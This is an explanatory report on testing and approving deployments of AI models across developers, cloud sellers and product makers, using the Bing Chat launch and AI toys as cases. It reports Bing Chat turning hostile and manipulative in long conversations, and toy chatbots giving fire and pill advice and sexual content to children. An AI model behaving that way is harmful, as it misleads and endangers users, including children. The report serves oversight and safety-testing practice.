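Many safety tests consist of a single question and answer, but some people talk to an assistant for hours. Bing Chat failed in long conversations. Indira Saravanan and Fraser review research suggesting that models answer harmful questions more readily after a long text, and that they can drift away from their usual helpful manner in conversations with no harmful content, such as a therapy session.

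Length alone may not be the cause, since random documents made the models safer in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment. But those documents were a few encyclopaedia articles, which are not much like a long, emotional conversation. Goh and colleagues left multi-turn tests for later work, so their pilot doesn't settle the question either.

The integrator can test the effect by asking the same difficult question at the start of a conversation, after 20 messages and after 100. The scripts should resemble what users actually do, including returning the next day if the product remembers earlier conversations. Testers should also check what happens when a conversation grows longer than the model can take in. Some apps then drop the oldest messages, which may include the one in which the woman mentioned her blood-pressure tablets.

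### The same model from different sellers

Two companies may run the same model differently. One may compress it to save money by storing its numbers less precisely, which is known as quantization. Companies may also use different software or settings, or make mistakes.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect such differences from the answers alone. A model picks its words partly at random, so two sets of answers will differ even if they come from identical copies. The test therefore measures whether answers differ more between the two sets than within each set. It scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character, and then calculates:

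distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both sets come from the same model, the terms should roughly cancel out. A large distance suggests that something has changed.

In summer 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints, the addresses software sends requests to, at nine companies selling four of Meta's Llama models. They compared the endpoints' answers with those from the files Meta had published, and 11 differed. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, while Microsoft's all passed. Some failing endpoints differed from the original as much as a completely different model would have. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

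Each audit cost less than a dollar, so an integrator can afford to repeat it often. In simulations with ten answers per question, the test typically detected an altered model about 77% of the time, so a model that passes may still have changed. A failure shows that the model's answers differ from the reference answers, not that the model has become less safe. For a model such as Claude, whose files are not public, the integrator could use answers from the developer's own API as the reference.

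More recent comparisons also found differences, though they mostly measured performance. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, and their scores on one coding test ranged from 80.5% to 86.2%. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that sellers of the same open model differed in speed, error handling and the length of text they accepted. A shorter limit could cut off an old message or part of a leaflet without any change to the model.

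The Chinese developer of the Kimi models has started checking the companies that sell access to them. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the developer's own API and other companies' versions, many of them due to wrong settings. The developer has published six checks, which take about 15 hours on two large servers, and it lets sellers test new models before release. The checks cover settings, images, mathematics, coding and the use of other software. None measures refusals, so a seller could pass them all with weakened safeguards.

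Refusals can also depend on the route a request takes to the model. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent identical biology research prompts to models from several companies and found refusal rates as much as 94.5 percentage points apart. Anthropic's API accounted for most of the spread. The study attributes this to the whole service that handled the requests, not just the underlying model. It didn't compare Claude across cloud sellers, but its result is a good reason for an integrator to do so before switching sellers.

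The differences can be far greater at unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined 24 endpoints at three such services, and 11 failed a check that they ran the model they advertised. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through the resellers. The study excluded authorised channels such as Microsoft's cloud, so its figures don't cover them.

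### Anthropic's faults of 2025

A fault can affect some channels far more than others, even when the developer wants them all to give the same results. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. One of them sent ordinary requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service. The peak on Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling models, was 0.18%. On Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests over about three weeks. The other two faults, one of which put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, didn't affect Bedrock or Vertex AI.

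A test on Vertex would almost certainly have missed a problem that was serious on Anthropic's own API. A test on Anthropic's API could likewise miss a different fault on Vertex, so each channel needs its own tests. Anthropic's usual tests missed these faults too, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read. The account covers answer quality and reports no safety failures, but a fault that can put Thai into an English sentence could plausibly also change a medication dose in an answer.

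### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant will soon serve the whole country and handle 2 million conversations a day. Testers run 3,000 conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that 3,000 independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. That rate would still mean about 2,000 failures a day. The real number could be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that.

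When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. To show with the same confidence that the assistant fails no more than once a day, the pharmacy would need about six million tests without a failure. If one of the original 3,000 tests had failed, the upper limit would rise from 2,000 to about 3,200 failures a day.

The same problem arises when a developer checks the companies that use its model. Suppose 1,000 products use the model, and the developer examines 30 at random and all of them pass. At 95% confidence, as many as 93 of the 1,000 could still be failing. To rule out ten or more failing products, the developer would have to examine about 260 and find that they all pass.

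These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. If 2% of the assistant's conversations are long and the testers only ask single questions, the tests don't cover 40,000 conversations a day. People trying to misuse the product look for weak points and try again when an attempt fails, so their success rate can be much higher than a random sample suggests.

The tests must also be independent. If 3,000 prompts are 100 questions worded 30 ways each, and all the wordings of a question pass or fail together, there are only 100 independent tests. The upper limit is then about 3%, or 60,000 failures a day. The 33,600 harder prompts in Singapore came from 1,600 basic ones, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Real failures can also cluster. Anthropic's system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so some people got many bad answers while most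 noticed nothing.

The person or program judging the answers has to recognise a failure. If a judge misses half the failures, the 2,000 becomes 4,000. On 100 answers, Indira Saravanan and Fraser's automated judge agreed with people 95% to 96% of the time about whether an answer was correct. That is good agreement for comparing models, but at the same rate 3,000 tests would produce 120 to 150 disputed answers, far more than the handful of failures the testers are looking for. People should therefore read every flagged answer and a sample of those that passed.

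For rare and serious harms, testers can learn much more from the same number of tests by concentrating on dangerous situations than by asking more routine questions, such as ones about hay fever. Suppose one conversation in a thousand mentions a possible overdose, which makes 2,000 a day. If 3,000 varied tests of such conversations produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, or two failures a day. These tests don't measure the failure rate in other conversations.

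### What each company should test

The developer can't test every future product, but it can build and test a few typical ones, with strict and permissive system prompts, documents that contain dangerous details, ordinary fine-tuning and long conversations. If safety drops sharply in one of these, integrators need to know before they design their products. The developer should also run the same tests on the service that customers will get from each cloud seller.

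The integrator should test the finished product with the filters and settings that the public will use. Goh and colleagues recommend giving testers a single API for the whole application, so they can send thousands of questions without knowing how it works inside. Someone should also try the product by hand, since testing through the API won't reveal a missing warning on the screen.

Neumann and Singh object that tests of this kind show what went wrong but not why. The integrator can partly solve this by repeating each failed test with one component removed or replaced. If a bad answer disappears when the leaflets are removed, for example, the leaflets are probably involved. This won't always work, because some failures come from a combination of components, and the integrator may not be able to switch off a cloud seller's filter.

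Before testing, the integrator has to decide what counts as a failure. Goh and colleagues treat refusals as a practical stand-in for safety when a chatbot should avoid a subject, but *RefusalBench* calls the rate of outright refusals a misleading measure. For the pharmacy, refusal is the wrong standard when someone reports an overdose. Pharmacists should write down the right response to each test question and include harmless questions that sound dangerous.

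### When to test again

A test result applies to the version that the testers used. The table lists changes that should prompt a new test.

| Change | What to test again | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Everything | Developer, then integrator |
| Edited system prompt | The whole product, with the old and new prompts side by side | Integrator |
| New document collection | Questions whose dangerous answers appear in the new documents | Integrator |
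| Fine-tuning, even on harmless data | All safety tests, several times and in the product's own answer format | Whoever trains the model, then integrator |
| New seller, compression or server software | Comparison with reference answers, then refusals and long conversations | Cloud seller and integrator |
| New filter settings | Harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them | Whoever runs the filter |
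| Memory or longer conversations | Long scripted conversations | Integrator |
| New country, language or age group | New questions written with people who know that group | Integrator |

To avoid weeks of work after a small change, the pharmacy can keep a few hundred of its most revealing questions and run them automatically after every edit, saving the full set for larger changes. It should also run the short set every day, even when it has changed nothing, because a cloud seller may have changed something on its own.

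Companies may keep using old models partly to avoid testing new ones. Li and colleagues found that older versions still received a lot of traffic after newer ones came out, and they suggest that customers stay with a version because they have already tested it. A developer that plans to retire a model should therefore give integrators enough time to test its replacement.

### Raising the user limit

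Limiting the number of users at first gives the companies something that no test can provide, which is a record of real conversations. The arithmetic for clean tests also gives a rough idea of how many of these they need to check before they raise the limit:

conversations to check = 3 × daily conversations after the increase ÷ (acceptable failures a day × share of failures that the checks catch)

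Suppose a pharmacy's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day and the pharmacy wants to allow 100,000. The pharmacy will accept up to five minor errors a day, such as a wrong opening time, and its checks catch half of them. Before expanding, it needs 120,000 checked conversations with no errors found, which takes 12 days. If the checks catch only one error in ten, it needs 600,000 conversations, which takes 60 days. Companies should therefore expand a channel more slowly when they can see less of what happens in it.

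If an error turns up, the pharmacy should fix it, add it to the test questions and start counting again, because the product has changed. When a harm would be unacceptable five times a day, the trial has to show that it happens less often, and by the formula that soon takes more conversations than a small trial can supply. The pharmacy then has to rely on tests that concentrate on that harm, and leave out the feature that could cause it until those tests go well.

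Relying on the count also means assuming that the new users will resemble the current ones. The companies can learn little from a trial with the pharmacy's own staff about how frightened parents will use the product in the middle of the night. Before each increase, the companies should check who has used the product so far and invite the missing groups into the trial.

Growth can change the system. Anthropic normally tries changes on small groups first, and its routing fault initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. That share reached 16% after a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers, a kind of change that growth can require. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems. A partner should raise the limit in steps, for example from 10,000 conversations a day to 30,000 and then to 100,000, and run continuous quality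 tests on its own live system after each increase.

The companies should set the acceptable number of failures before the trial starts, when good early results have not yet led anyone to promise a launch date. They should also agree on how many failures would make them lower the limit again, and try lowering it once during the trial to check that this works.

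## Approving a partner's release: the case of Bing Chat

A developer and its partner need to agree in advance who must approve opening the partner's product to its first users and raising the limit on their number. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant built on an OpenAI model, shows what can happen when that agreement is weak. Microsoft tried an early version of the model on the public in India before a joint safety board of the two companies had reviewed the test. The finished product then insulted and unsettled some of its first users.

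### The tests in India

Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature for Bing in India in late 2020, using earlier models and the code name Sydney. In 2022 it also ran what it later called a small "flight" there, a test that sends part of a live service's traffic to a new version. Some of the results came from an early version of GPT-4, a much newer model that OpenAI had not yet released.

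At least two users complained about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. One of them, Deepa Gupta, posted on November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT opened to the public. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports Gupta's account that the chatbot became rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen. *Items tagged bing* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply from the thread, in which the chatbot claimed to be "perfect and superior". Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble replies other people saw three months later.

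The complaints don't seem to have reached anyone who could act on them. Semafor reports that the customer service representative on the forum asked whether the post was about Bing. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

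### The launch and the long conversations

Microsoft launched the new Bing on February 7, 2023, as a limited preview with a waiting list, and planned to extend it to millions of people within weeks. In its announcement, Microsoft said Bing combined a "next-generation" OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT, with Microsoft's own techniques under the name Prometheus. It also claimed that it had worked with OpenAI on safeguards against harmful content. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied the possible harms and built ways to measure them.

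Problems appeared as soon as people got access. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *Bing* (2023) that Microsoft's demonstration had been full of errors, and he collected hostile replies from the chatbot. In the best-known conversation, the chatbot called itself Sydney, told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and insisted that he was unhappily married.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes his colleague Yusuf Mehdi arguing that same month that a company has to get a product out and test it with people. The argument has some merit, because few employees would spend an evening asking a search engine about its secret wishes, but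 Microsoft had already tested Sydney with people, and Gupta had described the problem on the company's forum about eleven weeks before the launch.

Microsoft mainly blamed long conversations. On February 15 it said that after 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. Two days later Microsoft limited users to 5 turns (a question and its reply) per conversation and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier messages. Microsoft said most people found their answer within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

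Microsoft soon began to relax the limits, allowing 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day from February 21, 15 and 150 by mid-March, and 30 and 300 in early June. Microsoft also restricted certain subjects. Mollman found that Bing ended the conversation when asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

The public had been using an early version of GPT-4 through a partner's product, Microsoft's Bing preview, for five weeks before OpenAI announced the model on March 14. Microsoft confirmed this the same day, GeekWire reported. By March 16, new users hardly had to wait for access, according to *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023).

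### What the safety board had approved

Most of what the public knows about the approval came out later. Roose (2024) described a joint OpenAI and Microsoft "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Roose he had heard that Microsoft ran the Indian test without the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

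Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said in the original version of the article, which NZ Herald reprinted, that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After publication he confirmed that the small flight had included results from an early GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though he said they received approval later. The lack of prior approval is the firmest fact in the dispute, because Microsoft eventually conceded it despite having good reason to deny it.

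Two later accounts concern what OpenAI's directors knew. The first is a 2025 book about OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt. The second is an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* and Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relay the investigation's main claims.

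| Account | Approval of GPT-4 | The test in India | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, June 2024 | A predecessor of the safety board approved the early 2023 release, according to Microsoft | Microsoft had no prior approval; the safety board found out from reports of odd behaviour | Kokotajlo, by name but second-hand; Microsoft confirmed the lack of prior approval |
| Hagey, 2025 | Altman told directors that the board had approved three enhancements; it had approved one | Altman did not tell the directors | Insiders' accounts |
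| The New Yorker, April 2026 | Altman told directors that a safety panel had approved GPT-4; a director asked for the documents and found that this was wrong | OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead | More than 100 interviews, some of them anonymous, and internal documents |

Hagey reports that two of the three enhancements had not been approved, while Gizmodo's version of The New Yorker's account refers only to GPT-4 as a whole. The two accounts may describe the same conversation in different detail, since in both a director checked Altman's assurance and found it wrong. Hagey identifies the director as Helen Toner.

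The accounts agree more closely on how the directors learned about the test in India. Windows Central, citing Hagey's reporting, reports that an independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended. The New Yorker names the director as Tasha McCauley and quotes Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, who said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Hilton supports Kokotajlo's account, but the two had campaigned together in 2024, so they may not be independent witnesses.

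It is less clear whether OpenAI knew about the test in advance. If it advised against the test, someone there must have known, yet Kokotajlo said the safety board learned of it only from reports of strange behaviour. Both could be true if the people who knew did not tell the board. Madhyamam's article also calls for caution because it places Microsoft's admission after The New Yorker's investigation, but a U.S. Senate (2024) letter to Altman had already mentioned the admission in August 2024. Separately, Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers from the early model.

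Sworn testimony has since supported a similar accusation, though probably about a different model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. The testimony is therefore evidence of how OpenAI treated approvals in general, but it doesn't settle the questions about Bing.

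Several of these witnesses had also fallen out with Altman. Toner voted to dismiss him as chief executive in November 2023, and Murati now runs another AI company. OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that an independent review found the dismissal was not due to concerns about product safety.

### Why Bing Chat behaved as it did

Without tests that change one component at a time, the evidence about the causes is indirect.

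The model itself may have been unfinished. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer, so the work began in about September 2022. A test in November would have come less than halfway through, and Bing Chat launched five weeks before the work ended. OpenAI's reported warning fits this explanation too.

Microsoft said that Sydney ran on earlier models in India and that only a small test release included GPT-4, so Gupta may well have been complaining about an older model. If so, two different models produced similar hostility, and the cause may be something they shared, such as Microsoft's instructions.

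Microsoft changed how the model worked. It said Bing ran on GPT-4 "customized for search", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). Willison suspected that a system prompt, possibly one that had leaked, controlled much of Bing's behaviour. Peter Salin, founder of the start-up Silo AI, suggested that Bing made mistakes because one of Microsoft's own smaller models usually wrote the first answer and GPT-4 wrote the later ones. The Decoder reports that Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, denied that first answers were generally worse. Even if Salin was right about the first answers, GPT-4 would still have written the hostile replies that came later.

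The evidence that long conversations brought out the problem is stronger. Microsoft could see the whole range of conversations and reached this conclusion within eight days of the launch. Ribas wrote that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". But length was probably not the only cause. By June Microsoft allowed 30 turns, twice the length at which it had first reported trouble, yet Digital Trends judged Bing Chat much better than it had been in February. Other changes to the model, the instructions or the permitted subjects probably helped.

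A good review can stop a hostile chatbot from reaching the public, although the lack of one does not cause the hostility. The safety board had no chance to review Bing Chat before the test in India, but Microsoft says the board's predecessor reviewed and approved the February launch. The reviewers may not have known about the complaints from India, or they may have known and accepted the risk. Either way, an approval step would have needed to include the results of earlier tests to be of much use.

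The best-supported explanation is that long conversations exposed a weakness in the combination of an early OpenAI model and Microsoft's additions, and that the companies failed to act on an early warning. It is unknown how much of the weakness came from the model and how much from the additions.

### Who can block a release

The Senate letter asked OpenAI which decision-makers could veto a release and when someone could overrule them. It also asked what level of capability brought a model before the Deployment Safety Board. A developer and its partner should answer such questions in their agreement before the partner receives the model.

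Each company should be able to block a release on its own. The developer knows the model's weaknesses, and the partner knows the product and its users, so a majority vote could overrule the only people who understand a particular danger. A company might use its veto for commercial reasons, especially when the partners also compete. To limit this, the agreement can require a written safety reason and a quick appeal to named senior executives, with the release on hold until they decide. If they overrule the veto, they should sign the decision and send it to both companies' directors.

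The developer also needs a practical way to enforce a veto. Whatever the rules were in 2022, Microsoft was able to put an early GPT-4 in front of users without the safety board's approval. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can limit the partner's access to the approved version, an approved number of requests and a fixed end date. It can't do this when the partner runs its own copy, so the partner should set up its release software so that an engineer cannot start a test without an approval number, and the contract should require the partner to stop when the developer asks.

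The people deciding whether to approve a release should also hear about its benefits. Willison had called the new Bing possibly one of the most "hilariously inappropriate" uses of AI so far, but after using it for a few days he wrote that it was "really good" because it could search the web and combine what it found. If reviewers ignore the downsides of delay, product teams have a stronger motive to go around them.

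### When a limited test counts as a release

A test should need approval whenever people outside the two companies will use an unreleased model, however few they are. A dangerous answer harms the person who receives it regardless of how many others took part. A small test can also grow gradually into a launch, with no obvious point at which to decide whether to approve it.

The level of review should depend on the test, since product teams may object that fully reviewing each of a large search engine's many small experiments would bring work to a halt. A new button colour needs no safety review. For a trial with a few hundred adult volunteers, one reviewer at each company could decide within a day. The full board should decide when the users do not know that they are trying a new model, when they include children, or when the model has abilities that no earlier product offered. Under these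 rules, the Indian test would have gone to the full board, since Madhyamam reports that the users were unaware of GPT-4.

Changes to safeguards need approval too. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns because longer ones had gone wrong, then raised the limit to 30 in less than four months. Each increase may have been sensible, but it exposed people to more of the long conversations that had caused problems. Each increase needs its own review, even if the previous stage went well, because a small trial can easily miss a rare failure.

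### The record that proves approval

Hagey's story about the three enhancements shows that "the board approved GPT-4" is too vague, because the reviewers may have approved the model for one use and not for another. The table shows what the approval record should contain when, for example, a pharmacy wants to try a new model in its assistant with customers in one city.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
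| Model | The exact version, because a brand name can cover several |
| Setup | System prompt 14, the May collection of leaflets and the current filter settings |
| Features | Typed questions approved; reading photographs of prescriptions not approved |
| Users | Up to 2,000 adults in one city, all of whom know that it is a trial |
| Period | June 1 to June 14 |
| Limits | 10 questions in a conversation |
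| Evidence | Test results, and all complaints from earlier trials |
| Reasons to stop | Any wrong dose that could cause serious harm |
| Decision | The names of the approvers at both companies, the date and time, and any objections |

An approval should count only if it is recorded, so that employees don't have to judge whether a senior colleague is telling the truth. According to Gizmodo, Murati checked Altman's claim with OpenAI's general counsel, who replied that he was "confused" about where Altman had got that impression. A chief technology officer can check with the general counsel, but a junior engineer may not dare to. Both of them, and the directors, should be able to look up the record themselves.

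The record should also show when the test began. Microsoft's test in India was approved after it began, and a list showing only "approved" would not show that people had used the model before then. The record should list a late approval as a breach of the rules, even when the reviewers conclude that the test was safe.

### Who must be told

The partner's support staff need to know about a test before it starts, because unhappy users will probably contact them first. They should know the product's name and any code name the chatbot might use for itself, and have someone to send worrying conversations to. The representative on Microsoft's forum could then have passed on Gupta's post.

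Someone at the partner should collect these complaints and send a summary of them to the approvers at both companies before each expansion. The summary should list where the team searched, because a report of zero complaints means little if nobody read the support forum.

Directors should hear promptly about any test that started without approval, any veto that an executive overruled and any serious harm, but they do not need to hear about every approved trial. The head of the safety board should tell them directly, since the chief executive may have taken part in the decision or may want to play it down. David Schizer, an expert witness in Musk's lawsuit, testified that a board cannot accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely telling others that it needed none. A board can't respond to such conduct unless someone reports it. Schizer was answering a lawyer's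 hypothetical question and did not judge whether such conduct had happened.

### Releases to selected partners in 2026

Developers have since limited some releases to partners as a precaution. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix security flaws in important software. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

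OpenAI chose the first customers for GPT-6 Astra and began the rollout on September 3, 2026. Over the following days, it planned to give paying ChatGPT users access and offer the model through its own API and the Microsoft and Amazon clouds. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

In both cases the developer chose which organisations got the new model first, and they knew it was new, whereas in India the partner started the test and the users did not know. A few days of early access leaves little time to learn from the first customers, and organisations that a developer selects may use a model differently from the public. OpenAI's separate limit on hacking abilities probably offers more protection than the short delay, because it stays in place after access widens. A partner agreement can work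 the same way, with a product approved for a large audience while its riskiest feature stays in a small trial.

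## Deciding who may build on the model

Few integrators negotiate with a developer the way Microsoft did with OpenAI. Most sign up on a website, pay by card and start building the same day, so the sign-up form may be the only time the developer asks what a product is for. A longer form and a human reviewer would catch more dangerous products but would also delay many harmless ones. Talking toys have become the best-documented test of how strictly developers screen products, because many makers of toys for young children say they use models from companies that don't allow children to use their own chatbots.

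### How OpenAI stopped reviewing applications

When OpenAI opened its API in 2020, it put applicants on a waiting list and reviewed every product before launch. In November 2021 it ended the waiting list, so anyone in a supported country could start experimenting immediately, but products still needed approval before public release. In March 2023, when it released the model behind ChatGPT through the API, it also ended the pre-launch review, saying that better automated monitoring had made this possible.

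One sensible reason for the change was that monitoring can show how a company uses the model, while an application describes only its plans. A reviewer who approves a homework helper in May won't know that it has become a companion chatbot by September. Review also takes a lot of time. Spending half an hour on each of the 4 million developers that OpenAI counted in October 2025 would take 2 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,100 people.

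Monitoring is much worse at showing who a product is for. A question about lighting matches looks the same whether a camper or a child asks it, unless something else in the request mentions the child. The provider could find this out with a single question on the sign-up form.

In April 2025 OpenAI also began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models, because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. The check helps OpenAI establish who is behind an account, but it doesn't show what they are building.

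### The rules on products for children

Every integrator accepts the developer's usage rules when it signs up. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have taken three different positions on products for children.

OpenAI's API rules let other companies build products for children under 13. Yet OpenAI tells the public that ChatGPT is not meant for that age group, as two US senators pointed out in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). The API rules prohibit companies from using the service to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18". *'Not for Kids'*, an article in the campaigning outlet The Defender that quotes at length from research by the consumer group PIRG, says OpenAI has published example prompts clearly aimed at children.

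Google forbids integrators to use its Gemini API in products directed at people under 18. Anthropic sets a minimum age of 18 for its own Claude app, but in 2025 its guidelines let other organisations serve minors through the API if they added safeguards such as age checks, content filters and a notice that the user is talking to an AI.

OpenAI's rule describes a bad outcome, and the integrator has to work out how to prevent it. Anthropic's conditions are easier to verify, because a reviewer can see whether a product has an age check. Google's ban is the simplest to state, but it works only if Google finds the products that break it.

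### FoloToy's teddy bear

PIRG's annual toy-safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, November 2025), tested four talking toys with AI chatbots, including Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. Some of the toys had safeguards that made them more suitable for children than an ordinary chatbot, but these varied in quality and sometimes broke down completely. One toy discussed sexual subjects at length and brought up ideas the researchers had not mentioned.

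Kumma did worst in the press accounts. According to Futurism, it gave detailed instructions for lighting a fire, advised on where to find pills and talked in depth about sexual fetishes.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that FoloToy had violated OpenAI's policies, and that OpenAI monitors and enforces those policies for every developer using the API (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, 2025). The U.S. PIRG Education Fund told its supporters that FoloToy had suspended sales of all its AI toys, and the letter from Senator Gillibrand's office says the company took steps to address the problems. But The Defender reports that FoloToy's products were on the market in March 2026.

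FoloToy openly sold a teddy bear under its own name, so it would probably have answered truthfully if OpenAI had asked about children on a sign-up form. OpenAI could then have looked at the bear before parents bought it.

### PIRG's sign-up test

PIRG next examined how a toy company gets access to a model. R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich published the results on March 2, 2026, as *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*. They applied for developer accounts at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc", which made it obvious that they might be planning a product for children.

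According to the report, as quoted in The Defender, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI asked only for basic information such as an email address and a credit card, and a ticked box confirming that the applicant had read the terms. Of the five companies, only Anthropic asked how the applicants intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

Once they had access, the researchers took less than 15 minutes on each of three platforms to build a chatbot that simulated a teddy bear for children. They also found 20 toys in online shops that were said to use OpenAI's technology, including Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur for children aged 4 to 8. Futurism reports that at least five toys were said to use Gemini, despite Google's ban.

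The test is good evidence of what the forms asked that day, because anyone could repeat it. It's weaker evidence of what happens later, because the simulated bears never reached the public. A developer might still notice a real toy once thousands of children were talking to it. Making, shipping and selling a toy also takes much longer than the 15 minutes needed to build a chatbot, so a developer has weeks or months to ask more questions. But the four companies missed an easy chance at sign-up to find out which accounts to watch. Cross told Futurism that in their place she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children.

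### Which model is inside a toy

PIRG based its toy counts on sellers' claims and did not verify which models the toys used. A seller may name a famous model to attract buyers, or leave the old model's name on the box after switching to a cheaper one.

Miko's robots show how hard it can be to tell which AI model a toy uses. PIRG listed Miko among the toys that run on Google's AI. But WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’* reports that Miko's engineers said the model in one of its robots, the Miko Mini, was designed from scratch. Both claims could be true if the company uses different models in different robots, but a parent has no way to check.

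FoloToy's case is harder to explain. In March 2026 it still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Futurism suggests that FoloToy may be making a false claim, may have opened a new account under another name, or may be using a model that OpenAI publishes for anyone to download. GPT-5.1 is not one of those models, so FoloToy's claim would be false in that last case too. FoloToy could also have bought access from a cloud seller or an unofficial reseller, in which case both companies' statements could be true.

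OpenAI could investigate this claim by buying one bear, saying an unusual sentence to it, and searching its own logs for that sentence. If the sentence turned up, OpenAI could identify the account that sent it. If it didn't, OpenAI could ask Microsoft and Amazon to search too, as far as those companies' contracts and records allowed. A failed search would not prove the claim false, since the toy might reword the sentence before sending it or the account might have zero data retention.

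### How well OpenAI enforces its rules

OpenAI says toymakers must keep minors safe and shield them from age-inappropriate content, such as graphic violence or sex. In its reply to PIRG's March report, it said that it requires all developers to follow strict policies, acts against those it finds breaking them, and runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless) to help protect minors.

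OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy shows that it will act on a public complaint. The suspension supports the claim about monitoring much less strongly, because OpenAI acted after PIRG had published its results. OpenAI's classifiers may have missed Kumma's conversations, or flagged them without anyone following up. OpenAI may also have suspended other toymakers without announcing it, so the known cases don't show its overall success rate.

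The Alilo Smart AI Bunny is a more troubling case, if its label is accurate. WSB-TV found that the toy was labeled on its box as using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. PIRG reported in December 2025 that the bunny would discuss sexual practices in detail. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that almost a year later, when PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, the bunny was one of two that gave sexually explicit answers. Either OpenAI had not cut the product off, or the toy was reaching the model by another route, or the label was wrong. The first two would be failures of OpenAI's enforcement, and the third would mean that a manufacturer was using OpenAI's name to sell an unsafe toy.

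Some of the evidence supports OpenAI's view that the toymaker matters. Only two of the seven toys gave explicit answers in 2026, and KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that Miko had greatly improved its robot since the previous year. The researchers had to question one of the two, the bunny, for about 20 minutes before its safeguards weakened, and the other, GoLabs' AI Panda, for 30 to 40 minutes. It is unknown how often a child would get that far.

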